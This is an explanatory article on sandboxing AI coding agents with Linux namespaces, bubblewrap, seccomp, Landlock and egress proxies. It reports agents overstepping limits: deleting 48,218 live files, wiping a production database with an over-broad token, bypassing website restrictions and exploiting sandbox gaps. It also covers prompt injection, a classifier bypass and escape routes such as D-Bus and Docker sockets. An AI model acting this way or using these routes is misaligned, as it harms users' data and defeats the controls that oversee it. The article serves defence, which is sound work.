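# Sandboxing AI-generated code: read-only sandboxes, Linux namespaces and privileged drivers

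## Why generated code needs a boundary, and how Linux grants access

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can read, write, contact or control. Web browsers have long used sandboxes to contain code from untrusted sites. Coding agents, which are AI models that edit files and run commands for a developer, pose the same problem. An agent has to run its code to find out whether it works, usually before anyone has read it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that such tools execute arbitrary code by design, with the same permissions as the user.

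Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in the way a web application reads dates. The agent edits one file and then runs the project's tests with `pytest`, a common test runner for Python, under the developer's own account. The test runner loads the patched file, the test files and the outside packages that the application uses. All of that code now runs as the developer. Without a sandbox it can reach:

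- the home directory, including the developer's other projects and start-up files such as `~/.bashrc`, which the command shell runs when the developer opens a terminal
- the SSH keys in `~/.ssh` and the cloud credentials in `~/.aws/credentials`, with which a program can log in to other machines as the developer
- environment variables, the named settings that a program receives when it starts, which often include access tokens
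- the network, meaning both the internet and any machine that the developer's computer can contact
- services on the same computer, such as a database or Docker, a program that starts and manages containers

Fixing the date bug requires very little of this access. The tests have to read the project and its packages, write a few temporary files and perhaps connect to a test database.

### Four sources of harm

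A test run can do damage because of a mistake, prompt injection, a malicious dependency, or a model working around a restriction to finish its task. Only prompt injection and malicious dependencies require an attacker.

In a Reddit post, since deleted, a developer described telling an agent to make repairs on copies and leave the live files alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the old test copy the agent tried to clear out contained 614 Windows junctions. Junctions look like folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The agent had written the clean-up script itself, and according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the script's safeguard did not cover directories nested below the junctions. In 103 seconds the script deleted 48,218 live files, along with the Git data that could have restored them. The script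 treated everything inside the copy as part of the copy. If the operating system had allowed the script to write only to the copy's real location, the deletions would have failed at the first live file.

File limits would not have helped PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, because the data its agent deleted was on its hosting provider's servers. According to founder Jer Crane's account, relayed in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment when it hit a credential problem and tried to solve it with an access token it had available. PocketOS had meant the token for a limited function, but it carried broad permissions at the hosting provider, and one request deleted the production database and its backups. Preventing the deletion would have required a narrower token or keeping the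 token out of the agent's reach.

Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or message that an AI model reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. In the date example, it could be in the bug report, a code comment or the project's history. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack. Programmers can fix the underlying cause of SQL injection because a database can separate commands from data. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks one part as instruction and another as data. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises them to limit the system's actions through safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI has also conceded that firm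 guarantees are hard to give, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

A malicious dependency can do harm without deceiving the model. If someone has put harmful code into a package that the application uses, the code runs when the tests load the package. An attacker can also combine harmful code with deceptive instructions. Simon Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a collection from his weblog, imagines a package with instructions to run a malicious helper program before the tests. That looks like ordinary set-up to an agent or a person in a hurry. An AI agent can be the attacker too. Willison describes a July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried and failed to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project, having apparently mistaken the project for part of its exercise.

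That agent was pursuing its assigned task, which is also how work-arounds arise. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models getting past restrictions on real websites, with minimal real-world impact. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that the model looks for another way when it cannot finish the task as given. Models also take advantage of mistakes in a sandbox's configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of transcripts from the company's recent internal evaluations found such cases, but none in which a model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. An environment can also be open without its owners knowing.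 Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes one set of intrusions to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

How strong the boundary has to be depends on which of these harms it is meant to stop. Almost any barrier will stop a mistaken deletion. A persistent model will try other routes, so even a gap that nobody would hit by accident matters. An adversary can prepare an attack in advance, possibly one on the operating system itself.

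### How Linux decides what a process may do

A running program, called a process, can calculate in its own memory but cannot directly access the disk, the network or other hardware. To do that, it makes a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Opening a file, connecting to a server and starting another program all require system calls. The kernel is the natural place to enforce a limit because this is true of every programming language, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

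The Linux kernel normally grants access based on which user a process belongs to. Each process has numeric user and group IDs, and a child process inherits copies of its parent's, as the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* explains. When the developer's shell starts the agent and the agent starts `pytest`, both run under the developer's user ID, which doesn't record who wrote the code.

The Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* describes nine permission bits for each file, in three sets that apply to the file's owner, its group and everybody else. The three bits in each set allow reading, writing and execution. The kernel compares the process's IDs with the file's to decide which set applies. A private SSH key is normally accessible only to its owner, so other people with accounts on the machine can't read it, but the tests can because they run as the owner. These permissions separate users,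 but generated code also needs to be separated from other programs run by the same user.

A file's path also doesn't reliably show where the file is. The Linux counterpart to the Windows junction is the symbolic link, and the kernel follows up to 40 of them when resolving a path. A path that begins inside the project can therefore lead to a file in the home directory.

On a traditional Unix system, the superuser, called root, has user ID 0 and bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks. An ordinary user's process can gain root's powers by starting a root-owned program marked "set-user-ID", because the kernel runs such a program with the user ID of the file's owner (Linux Programmer's Manual, *EXECVE(2)*).

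Linux has since divided root's power into units called capabilities, which the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists. One capability lets a process ignore file permissions, another lets it reconfigure the network, and another lets it set the clock. The division is meant to limit damage, so that an attacker who takes over a program with one capability gains less than one who takes over a program running as root. But the capabilities vary widely in scope. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers mounting filesystems and dozens of unrelated operations, and *capabilities(7)* says it could plausibly be called "the new root". To judge how much power a process has, one therefore needs to know which capabilities it holds as well as whether it runs as root.

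A process can inherit access that none of these rules would grant it. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks permission and returns a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file in later reads and writes. By default, these descriptors stay open when the process starts a new program, according to the current manual page that Ubuntu distributes. If the agent has a credentials file open when it launches the tests, the tests may be able to read it even in a sandbox that hides the file's path. To prevent this, the launching program has to close such descriptors or mark them to close automatically. The launching program also passes environment variables to the new one, so the tests can receive a token from the developer's shell without opening any file.

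A process can also gain access through local services, because a service acts with its own permissions, not those of the process that contacts it. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox manual for its coding agent Claude Code, warns that allowing a sandbox to use Docker's control socket effectively gives it access to the whole host.

A Docker container is a set of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine, through features called namespaces, and usually a limited share of memory and processor time. The container has no kernel of its own, so when tests running in it open a file, their system call goes to the same kernel that serves the developer's browser and mail. The container's isolation therefore depends on the security of the host's kernel. In a virtual machine, the system call would go to a second kernel inside the virtual machine.

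### Checking a command and limiting a process

Coding agents commonly combine permission rules with a sandbox. Permission rules determine, before a command runs, whether to allow it, refuse it or ask the user. A sandbox limits the process while it runs. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a manual for its agent Codex, treats the two as separate settings. The sandbox determines which files Codex can change and whether it can use the network, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask before continuing. Test runners, package managers and `git` inherit the sandbox's limits when Codex starts them.

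The command `pytest` is the same whether the tests check date formats or copy the contents of `~/.ssh`, so a rule that checks only the command can't distinguish the two. As NVIDIA points out, once the command has started a process, the agent application can neither see nor control what that process does. The kernel, however, receives each system call as it happens. It can refuse to open a key file no matter which program makes the call, or how many other programs are between that program and the agent.

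Command checks have nevertheless become much better. Claude Code's "auto mode" adds a classifier that checks whether each action is safe, and Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack it with 72 prompt-injection scenarios. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts against three Claude models succeeded. That is a strong result for those scenarios, but it doesn't rule out new attacks. Later that summer, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack that, by his account, got past auto mode about 80 per cent of the time. The check passed a command that looked harmless, but the command's effect depended on another file in the directory. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no home directory or keys, and Willison agrees.

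However, a sandbox enforces only the policy it is given. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the working directory and can contact an internet domain only after the user approves it, but they can read most of the computer, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`, and they inherit the environment variables. Under those defaults, the tests for the date fix could not alter `~/.bashrc`, but they could read the SSH key, and only the network restriction would prevent them from sending it to an outsider. Permission rules are still useful, partly because Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside this sandbox, and partly because the kernel cannot determine some things, such as whether the user wanted the agent to deploy anything today.

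### Gates, drivers and the dispute over the main boundary

Sending the date fix to the project's shared repository takes a credential. The tests serve as a gate, a check whose result decides whether a change goes forward. The driver is the trusted program outside the sandbox that starts gates, reads their results and performs the steps that need credentials or write access. Here the driver would start `pytest` in a sandbox that holds the patched project and no keys, wait for it to finish, and read the exit code, a number that is zero when the tests pass. If the code is zero, the driver would use its own token to send the patch to the repository. This keeps the token away from the tests, but the driver still acts on a result that came from code nobody has read.

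Engineers disagree about where the main boundary should lie. Some favour a light sandbox on the shared kernel, arguing that restrictions with little enough overhead to apply to every command will prevent most of the harm that actually occurs. Others argue that untrusted code belongs in a virtual machine with its own kernel, because a single flaw in the host's kernel can undo all of those restrictions. A third group puts the main boundary between the code and the credentials, so that generated code runs where there is nothing worth stealing and a small driver performs every privileged operation. The choice depends on how often code escapes through flaws in a shared kernel, how often trusted programs outside the sandbox can be misused, whether a driver can safely rely on a passing test, and how much delay and inconvenience developers will accept before they switch the protection off.

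## How Linux namespaces build a read-only sandbox

A Docker container uses namespaces that each separate one resource, such as the mounted files, the process numbers or the network. Bubblewrap (`bwrap`), a much smaller program than Docker, uses the same namespaces to run a single command in a sandbox. It needs neither a background service nor administrator rights, so the driver in the date-fix example could start a fresh sandbox for every test run.

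### What each namespace hides

The Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types of namespace. Creating most of them requires the broad capability `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, because the creator can change the resource for every process that later joins the namespace. Since Linux 3.8, any process can create a user namespace without this capability, and doing so gives it the right to create the other types.

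A user namespace separates user IDs, group IDs and capabilities. According to *user_namespaces(7)*, the process that creates one receives every capability inside it and none outside it. If the process then creates a mount namespace, the kernel records the user namespace as its owner and checks later mount requests against the process's capabilities in that user namespace. An ordinary user can therefore rearrange the files that sandboxed processes see without being able to change what processes outside the sandbox see. A program can request all its namespaces in one system call, because the kernel always creates the user namespace first.

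These capabilities apply only to resources that belong to a namespace. The calendar clock and the kernel's loadable modules don't belong to one, so a process with every capability in its own user namespace still can't set the date or load a module. It also can't mount a disk, but it can mount a few filesystems that the kernel generates, including tmpfs, which keeps files in memory.

A user namespace alone hides very little, because the kernel translates a process's IDs back to the host's IDs before checking file permissions. A process that appears as root inside the namespace but belongs to the developer outside it can still read the developer's SSH key.

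Some administrators turn this feature off for ordinary users because it exposes parts of the kernel that only root could otherwise reach, and attackers have found flaws there. Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements* explains that turning it off makes some attacks on the kernel harder but stops other software from sandboxing itself. Debian leaves it on. The old workaround for systems with the feature off was to install `bwrap` as a set-user-ID program with root's powers, but several bugs in `bwrap` then gave ordinary users root access to the whole machine. Version 0.12.0, released in August 2026, no longer supports running it that way.

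A mount namespace has its own list of mounts, the points at which filesystems join the file tree. According to *mount_namespaces(7)* in the Linux man-pages, the list starts as a copy of the creator's, so a program in a new mount namespace still sees the same home directory and the same keys. Any protection comes from the changes a sandbox tool then makes to this copy. Linux can also pass new mounts from one namespace to another, so that a newly inserted disk, for example, appears in all of them. A sandbox tool has to stop this at least from the sandbox to the host, or its changes could alter the host's file tree.

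A PID namespace has its own process numbers, starting at 1. Processes inside it cannot see or signal those outside, although all of them remain visible from the host. To hide the outside processes fully, the sandbox also needs a new copy of `/proc`, the directory where the kernel publishes information about processes. Otherwise, the host's `/proc` would still list the developer's other programs.

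A network namespace has its own network devices, addresses and ports. The one that bubblewrap creates contains only a loopback device, which connects the sandbox to itself. `localhost` therefore refers to the sandbox, and the tests can't reach a database on the developer's `localhost`. They can still reach any Unix socket, which programs on the same machine use to communicate, if its path is visible in the sandbox.

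The remaining types hide less:

- An IPC namespace separates System V shared memory and semaphores and POSIX message queues, which are ways for programs to exchange data. Pipes and Unix sockets with a file path are unaffected.
- A UTS namespace has its own hostname. The sandbox can't rename the developer's computer.
- A cgroup namespace hides the sandbox's place in the host's hierarchy of cgroups, or control groups, which are sets of processes whose resource use the kernel counts and can limit. The namespace itself imposes no limit.
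- A time namespace changes two clocks that count elapsed time, such as the time since the computer started. It leaves the calendar date alone, and `bwrap` does not create one, so tests of date handling see the real date.

### How bubblewrap builds the sandbox

Most of the file restrictions depend on bind mounts. A bind mount makes an existing file or directory appear at another place in the file tree, without copying it. If the mount is read-only, the kernel blocks any change to a file through that mount, even if the file's permission bits allow it. The restriction applies only to the mount, so the driver can still edit the same file through the host's file tree.

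CentOS, a Linux distribution, publishes the source code of an older version of `bwrap`, in which the work proceeds as follows:

1. `bwrap` sets a flag on itself called `no_new_privs`, which every program it starts inherits. From then on, starting a set-user-ID program confers no extra power.
2. It creates a child process in the new namespaces with a single system call. The original process stays outside to wait for the result.
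3. The child stops its mounts from spreading to the host. It then mounts an empty tmpfs as its root directory, keeping the host's file tree temporarily available under `/oldroot`.
4. It builds the new file tree under `/newroot`, taking the file options in the order in which the caller gave them. For a read-only bind mount, it attaches the directory along with any mounts beneath it, and then sets them to read-only.
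5. If the caller has asked for `/proc`, it mounts a new one that shows only the sandbox's processes. For `/dev`, it creates a small tmpfs with a few harmless devices, such as `/dev/null` and the random number generator, and leaves out the disks.
6. It detaches `/oldroot` and makes `/newroot` the root directory. No path now leads to a host file that the caller did not include.
7. It gives up its capabilities, loads a system-call filter if the caller has supplied one, and starts the command.

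Between the last two steps, `bwrap` sometimes creates a second user namespace. Mounting the filesystem for terminals requires a root user inside the namespace, so the child briefly appears there as root. The second namespace restores the developer's usual ID before the command starts.

`bwrap` applies the file options in order, so a later mount can cover an earlier one. `--ro-bind / /` followed by `--tmpfs /home` shows the host's files with an empty `/home`. In the opposite order, the bind mount covers the empty directory, and the host's home directories are visible.

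### A test run with read-only source

Suppose the driver has put the patched web application in `/srv/gate/datefix`, with Python and the application's packages in a subdirectory called `.venv`. On a 64-bit PC with a current Debian-type system, this command runs the tests:

```
bwrap \
  --unshare-all --unshare-user --disable-userns \
  --new-session --die-with-parent \
  --clearenv --setenv PATH /usr/bin --setenv HOME /tmp \
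  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib \
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --size 268435456 --tmpfs /tmp \
  --ro-bind /srv/gate/datefix /work \
  --remount-ro / \
  --chdir /work \
  /work/.venv/bin/python -m pytest -p no:cacheprovider
```

The options have the following effects, according to the manual page, Arch Linux's *bwrap*:

- `--unshare-all` creates new user, IPC, PID, network, UTS and cgroup namespaces. The mount namespace needs no option because `bwrap` always creates one.
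- `--unshare-user` makes the user namespace compulsory. `--unshare-all` alone asks for one only "if possible", and the next option requires it.
- `--disable-userns` prevents the tests from creating user namespaces of their own, in which they would regain capabilities and could rearrange the file tree.
- `--new-session` disconnects the sandbox from the developer's terminal, so the tests can't type commands into it.
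- `--die-with-parent` kills everything in the sandbox when `bwrap` or the driver exits. Without it, a background process that the tests had started could continue after `bwrap` had reported the result.
- `--clearenv` removes the environment variables, apart from the current directory and those that a later `--setenv` supplies. Here the tests receive a search path for programs and a home directory.
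- `--ro-bind /usr /usr` makes the system's programs and libraries readable.
- The three `--symlink` options recreate the links through which programs find `/bin`, `/lib` and `/lib64`.
- `--proc` and `--dev` add the new `/proc` and the minimal `/dev`.
- `--size 268435456 --tmpfs /tmp` provides 256 MiB of scratch space in memory. `--size` applies only to the `--tmpfs` that follows it.
- `--ro-bind /srv/gate/datefix /work` makes the patched project appear, read-only, at `/work`.
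- `--remount-ro /` makes the temporary root directory read-only too. It affects only that one mount, so `/tmp` remains writable.
- `--chdir /work` starts the command in the project directory.

The last line starts the test runner, `pytest`. Its `-p no:cacheprovider` option turns off a cache that `pytest` would otherwise try to write into the project.

Suppose the patch contains code that attempts three things it shouldn't do. First, it tries to open `/work/app/dates.py` for writing, perhaps to change the function under test. The developer owns the file and its permission bits allow writing, but the kernel refuses with the error "Read-only file system". Changing the permission bits fails for the same reason.

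The code can't make the mount writable either, because that requires a capability in the user namespace that owns the mount, and `bwrap` has given up all its capabilities. Even without `--disable-userns`, creating another user namespace would not help, because a read-only setting becomes locked when a mount passes into a less privileged namespace, according to draft manual text quoted in a message by Biederman, a Linux kernel developer.

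Next, the code tries to read the private key in `/home/dev/.ssh`. This fails with "No such file or directory" because the sandbox has no `/home`. Looking in `~/.ssh` also fails because the home directory is now the empty `/tmp`. The kernel never gets as far as checking the key's permission bits, so running the tests under the developer's user ID doesn't expose the key.

Finally, the code tries to connect to a server on the internet. The sandbox's only network device is the loopback device, so the kernel returns the error "Network is unreachable". If the code uses the server's name instead of its numeric address, the name lookup fails first. Connections to `localhost` use the sandbox's own loopback device, so they succeed only if the tests have started a program that listens there. A project that needs a test database can therefore start one inside the sandbox.

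When `pytest` finishes, `bwrap` exits with the same exit code, which the driver reads as the gate's result. The kernel then discards `/tmp` and the rest of the temporary file tree.

Some test suites have to write into the project directory, for example to compile part of the application. For these, the driver can replace the project's `--ro-bind` with `--overlay-src /srv/gate/datefix --tmp-overlay /work`. The tests can then write to the project, but `bwrap` keeps all changes in memory and discards them afterwards, so the original files stay protected. The test result is weaker evidence, though, because the tests can overwrite `dates.py` and pass on code that differs from the patch. If only one build directory has to be writable, it is better to put it in `/tmp` and leave the source read-only.

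### What read-only mounts do not prevent

A read-only mount prevents a program from changing files but not from reading them. Many examples of `bwrap` begin with `--ro-bind / /`, which keeps every program and library in its usual place but also exposes every file the developer can read, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. The command above avoids this by starting from an empty file tree, but the project directory may still contain secrets, for example in a `.env` settings file or in Git's configuration. Even without network access in the sandbox, the tests can print a password, and the driver will usually pass their output back to the agent, which may have network access. The driver should therefore test a clean copy of the project that contains no credentials.

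Inherited file descriptors are another gap. If the driver has a file open for writing, the tests can write to it however the sandbox mounts the directory. In the source code that CentOS distributes, `bwrap` closes such descriptors in its own helper process but passes them on to the command. The driver therefore has to close them, which Python's `subprocess` module does by default, except for standard input, output and error.

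`--clearenv` has a similar limit. It controls which variables the command inherits, but `bwrap` and the helper process it keeps running in the sandbox both start with the driver's full environment, and the old values can remain in the helper's memory. If the driver starts `bwrap` with an empty environment, no process in the sandbox holds the tokens.

Unix sockets also work through a read-only mount, because connecting to one doesn't change the socket file. A new network namespace doesn't block sockets that have a file path. One example in the bubblewrap README is D-Bus, a message system through which Linux programs call each other's functions. If a sandbox contains a D-Bus socket, code in the sandbox can use it to have the service manager systemd run commands outside. Docker's control socket poses the same risk. These sockets are usually in `/run`, which the example command leaves out. If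 the tests need a particular service, a filter such as `xdg-dbus-proxy` can restrict which D-Bus messages get through.

`bwrap` applies the read-only setting only to mounts that exist when it builds the sandbox. The version in the CentOS code still accepts new mounts from the host, so if somebody attaches a disk beneath `/srv/gate/datefix` during the test run, the disk can appear in the sandbox and may be writable.

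None of the namespaces limits how much processor time or memory the tests use. A faulty patch could contain an endless loop or start processes until the developer's computer stops responding. The `--size` option limits only `/tmp`, and the tests can also fill the tmpfs at `/dev` or simply allocate memory. *Namespaces*, capabilities and cgroups are separate mechanisms, as *Linux containers in 500 lines of code* points out, and limiting resources is the job of cgroups. On a system that uses systemd, the driver can start `bwrap` in a cgroup with limits:

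```
systemd-run --user --scope \
  -p MemoryMax=1G -p MemorySwapMax=0 \
  -p CPUQuota=200% -p TasksMax=256 \
  env -i /usr/bin/bwrap ...
```

The dots stand for the options shown earlier. The sandbox can now use up to 1 GiB of memory, no swap space, the equivalent of two processors, and 256 processes and threads. Files in tmpfs count toward the memory limit, so it covers `/tmp` and `/dev` together. If the tests exceed it, the kernel kills one or more of their processes. `env -i` starts `bwrap` with the empty environment recommended above. These limits work only if the system lets the user's own systemd instance control these resources. The driver's author should check this, because older systems do not always allow it for processor time.

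Cgroups can slow down disk access but do not limit how much disk space a program uses. The example needs no such limit inside the sandbox because everything writable is in memory. If the driver adds a writable directory on the disk, it should give that directory a quota or its own filesystem. The driver also has to limit the length of the test output, which it may be saving to a log file, and stop test runs that take too long.

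### Who sets the policy

According to the bubblewrap security document, the level of protection is "entirely determined by the arguments" passed to the program, which is not "a complete, ready-made sandbox with a specific security policy". Some callers use it only to give a program different libraries, with no security purpose. Whoever writes the arguments is therefore responsible for the security model, which for AI-generated code means the developer of the coding agent or the driver.

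The history of `--new-session` illustrates this division. In January 2017, Debian repaired a flaw that let a sandboxed program send keystrokes to the terminal the user had started it from. According to Debian's changelog (2026), the first repair detached every sandbox from the terminal. This broke interactive shells, and nine days later Debian made the protection optional. The bubblewrap project attributes the flaw to Flatpak, a desktop application installer that uses `bwrap`, because Flatpak had not supplied the necessary restriction. A `bwrap` command without `--new-session` or an equivalent system-call filter still runs tests normally, but an author who copies it can repeat Flatpak's mistake.

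A sandbox with correct arguments can still fail if `bwrap` carries them out incorrectly. McVittie (2026), in *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox*, describes a flaw in the code that builds the file tree. When older versions created files and directories for the sandbox, they did not ensure that paths under the new root stayed there. Symbolic links in an untrusted directory could cause `bwrap` to create the files on the host, with the permissions of the user who had started it. This happened before the sandboxed program started, so restrictions on that program could not prevent it. Version 0.12.0 has the kernel resolve these paths strictly within the new root.

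McVittie names Flatpak as an affected program, but a project that an agent has edited is also an untrusted directory. The example command reduces the risk by creating nothing beneath `/work`. An option such as `--tmpfs /work/build` could increase it, since `bwrap` might have to create `build` inside the project. Every version before 0.12.0 has the flaw. In December 2026, Debian's *bubblewrap* page listed 0.12.0 for the stable release and 0.13.1 for testing, but still 0.8.0, last updated in 2024, for the previous stable release. Version 0.8.0 accepts every option in the example command, so a successful test run doesn't show that `bwrap` is up to date.

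Other tools differ mainly in how much of the policy they supply. The standard Linux command `unshare` supplies the least, so its user has to mount `/proc` and `/dev` and switch to a new root directory by hand, as the commands in *Rootless Containers* illustrate. nsjail, a sandbox tool from Google, resembles bubblewrap but includes resource limits. Firejail targets desktop programs, and systemd can apply restrictions to the services it starts.

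| Tool | Starting file tree | What it provides | What the caller still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `unshare` | The host's | New namespaces | Build the file tree and set resource limits |
| bubblewrap | Empty | Bind mounts, new `/proc` and `/dev`, removal of capabilities | Choose every mount and set resource limits |
| nsjail | Empty, or a directory the caller chooses | Mounts, resource limits and a language for system-call filters | Write the configuration |
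| Firejail | The host's, with some paths hidden or read-only | Ready-made profiles for desktop programs | Check that a profile suits the tests |
| systemd settings | The host's, restricted by settings such as `ProtectSystem=` and `ProtectHome=` | File, network and resource limits in one service definition | Define a service, usually as an administrator |

For a test gate, starting from an empty tree is safer than starting from the host's tree, because a forgotten option then causes a missing file and a failed test instead of silently leaving a secret readable. However, someone has to find out which files each project needs.

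Bubblewrap's developers also object that Firejail is a set-user-ID program with many desktop features, whereas they consider a small privileged program much easier to check. One of them also argues that lists of permitted paths are unreliable because users and administrators can arrange paths in so many ways. The first argument is stronger now that `bwrap` no longer runs with root's powers. The second applies to bubblewrap too, since the flaw repaired in August 2026 was a mistake about where a path led.

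## The case for a light sandbox on the shared kernel

A coding agent can delete files outside its project, read a key it does not need, or send data to an unapproved server without exploiting a flaw in the kernel. A kernel that works as intended can block each of these actions, so engineers who favour a light sandbox see little reason to start a virtual machine for every test run. Bubblewrap does not even need an image, the packaged file tree from which a container starts, so an agent can use it for every command, not only those judged risky. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both build their Linux sandboxes on Bubblewrap.

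### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the article that introduced Claude Code's sandbox, starts with the problem that people may stop reading what they approve after enough permission prompts. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Without a sandbox, Claude Code asks before it changes a file or runs a command, except for a few harmless commands such as `echo`. For the date fix, the developer might have to approve an edit, a test run, another edit and another test run. If the developer stops reading them, the prompts slow the work down without making it safer.

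With a sandbox, the developer approves a set of limits once, and the agent asks again only when it needs to exceed them. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. OpenAI also cites approval fatigue as a reason for sandboxing Codex, and adds that users no longer have to rely on the agent's intentions alone.

The 84 per cent figure measures interruptions, not security. Anthropic does not report how many developers or commands it covers, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Claude Code's auto mode can also replace prompts without a sandbox. A better argument for the sandbox is that its limits still apply when auto mode's classifier, or a tired developer, approves the wrong command.

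Anthropic also argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Suppose hostile code runs during the date-fix tests. If the sandbox leaves the network open, the code can send out anything it can read, such as an SSH key. If the sandbox restricts only the network, the code can change `~/.bashrc`, and the developer's next terminal will run the altered file outside the sandbox.

### Filtering system calls with seccomp

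Seccomp is a Linux filter that blocks chosen system calls for a process and its children. Most programs never use many of Linux's system calls. Each call runs kernel code that may contain a bug, so blocking the unused ones leaves less of the kernel open to attack.

To install a filter, an ordinary process must first set `no_new_privs`, the flag that stops set-user-ID programs from granting extra privileges. Otherwise, the filter could interfere with a program that has more privileges than the process that installed the filter. The process then gives the kernel a short program in a restricted language called BPF. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the kernel runs this program at every later system call and passes it the call's number, its arguments and the processor architecture. The filter can allow the call, return an error in its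 place, kill the process, or refer the decision to another program.

Child processes inherit the filter. They can add their own if the first one permits it, and when two filters conflict, the kernel applies the stricter one. So if a sandbox tool loads a filter before starting `pytest`, the filter applies to everything `pytest` starts.

Seccomp cannot protect particular files. A program that opens a file passes the kernel the memory address of the path, and a filter cannot read that memory. This restriction is deliberate, because another part of the program could change the path after the filter had checked it. A filter can therefore block the system call that opens files, but it cannot allow `dates.py` and refuse the SSH key. A filter that blocks a call by its number must also check the architecture, because some processors support several ways of making system calls, and the same number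 can mean different calls. The Linux kernel documentation describes seccomp as a tool for people who build sandboxes, not as a sandbox.

### Restricting files with Landlock

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets an ordinary process give up access to files or network ports for itself and its children. According to *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the process first lists the kinds of action it wants to control, such as reading and writing files, and Landlock denies them all by default. The process then adds rules that permit some of these actions beneath particular directories, for example reading and running programs under `/usr`. Finally, it sets `no_new_privs` and applies the rules to itself. It can add restrictions later but cannot remove them.

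Mounts determine which files a process sees, whereas Landlock leaves the file tree as it is and refuses certain actions. In the earlier bubblewrap example, the SSH key did not exist inside the sandbox. Under Landlock, the tests could still find out that the key exists, but the kernel would refuse to open it. Landlock doesn't need user namespaces, so it works where an administrator has disabled them.

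However, Landlock's rules only grant access, which makes exceptions difficult. If one rule allows writing throughout the project, adding a rule that allows only reading in `.git` doesn't block writes there, because one matching grant is enough. A second set of rules could narrow the first, but it would have to list everything in the project that should stay writable. A single read-only bind mount over `.git` would make the same exception.

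Landlock rules follow files through bind mounts, but a rule for a directory does not apply to an overlay of it, which combines the directory with a separate layer for changes. If a driver uses `--tmp-overlay` so that tests can write into the project, any Landlock rules have to cover the combined directory.

The network rules cover TCP and UDP ports but not destinations. A process allowed to connect to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, can do so on any server it can reach.

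Salaün's October 2026 text also describes rules that stop a process from using capabilities or creating namespaces, which could block access to some of the kernel code that user namespaces expose. The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.2 does not yet include these rules. Salaün recommends that programs apply whichever restrictions the running kernel supports. A program that does this can have weaker protection on an older kernel, so its author has to decide whether it should run there.

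### From no network to an egress allowlist

An egress allowlist is the list of network destinations that sandboxed code may reach. Many tasks need one because they have to download a package or contact a service, and a new network namespace blocks everything. To enforce the list, the sandbox tool removes all direct network access and then adds a single controlled route:

1. The tool starts the command in a network namespace with no outside connection.
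2. Outside the sandbox, it runs a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs.
3. It makes a Unix socket visible in the sandbox, through which the sandbox can reach the proxy despite the network namespace.
4. Inside the sandbox, a small relay program listens on `localhost` and passes traffic to the socket. Claude Code uses `socat` for this.
5. Environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` direct programs to the relay.
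6. The proxy compares each requested hostname with the allowlist and either makes the connection or refuses it.

Hostile code gains nothing by ignoring the environment variables, because it has no other route. Harmless programs that ignore them also cannot connect, even to an allowed host. Anthropic lists plain `ssh` and most database drivers as examples.

The proxy can normally read the hostname but not the encrypted content, so if the list includes `github.com`, the tests may be able to upload data there as well as download it. The proxy also relies on the hostname a program requests to identify the server that handles the request. Anthropic warns that the two don't always match, and recommends that anyone who needs a stronger guarantee use a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

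An allowed hostname can also resolve to a private address, such as a service on the developer's own machine. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address the name resolved to. It now refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, unless the user has allowed the address too. Codex makes a similar check, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that a name could resolve to one address during the check and another during the connection. To prevent this, the proxy would have to connect to the address it had checked. OpenAI advises users who face this threat to add network limits at a lower level.

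### How Codex applies the limits

By default, Codex uses its sandbox and has no network access. In read-only mode, it can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can edit files and run routine commands in the project and in temporary directories. The recommended mode is workspace-write for folders under version control and read-only for others.

OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* explains how Codex calls `bwrap`. For a project in `/home/dev/datefix`, the main options in workspace-write mode would look like this:

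```
bwrap --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
  --ro-bind / / \
  --proc /proc \
  --bind /tmp /tmp \
  --bind /home/dev/datefix /home/dev/datefix \
  --ro-bind /home/dev/datefix/.git /home/dev/datefix/.git \
  --ro-bind /home/dev/datefix/.codex /home/dev/datefix/.codex \
  ...
```

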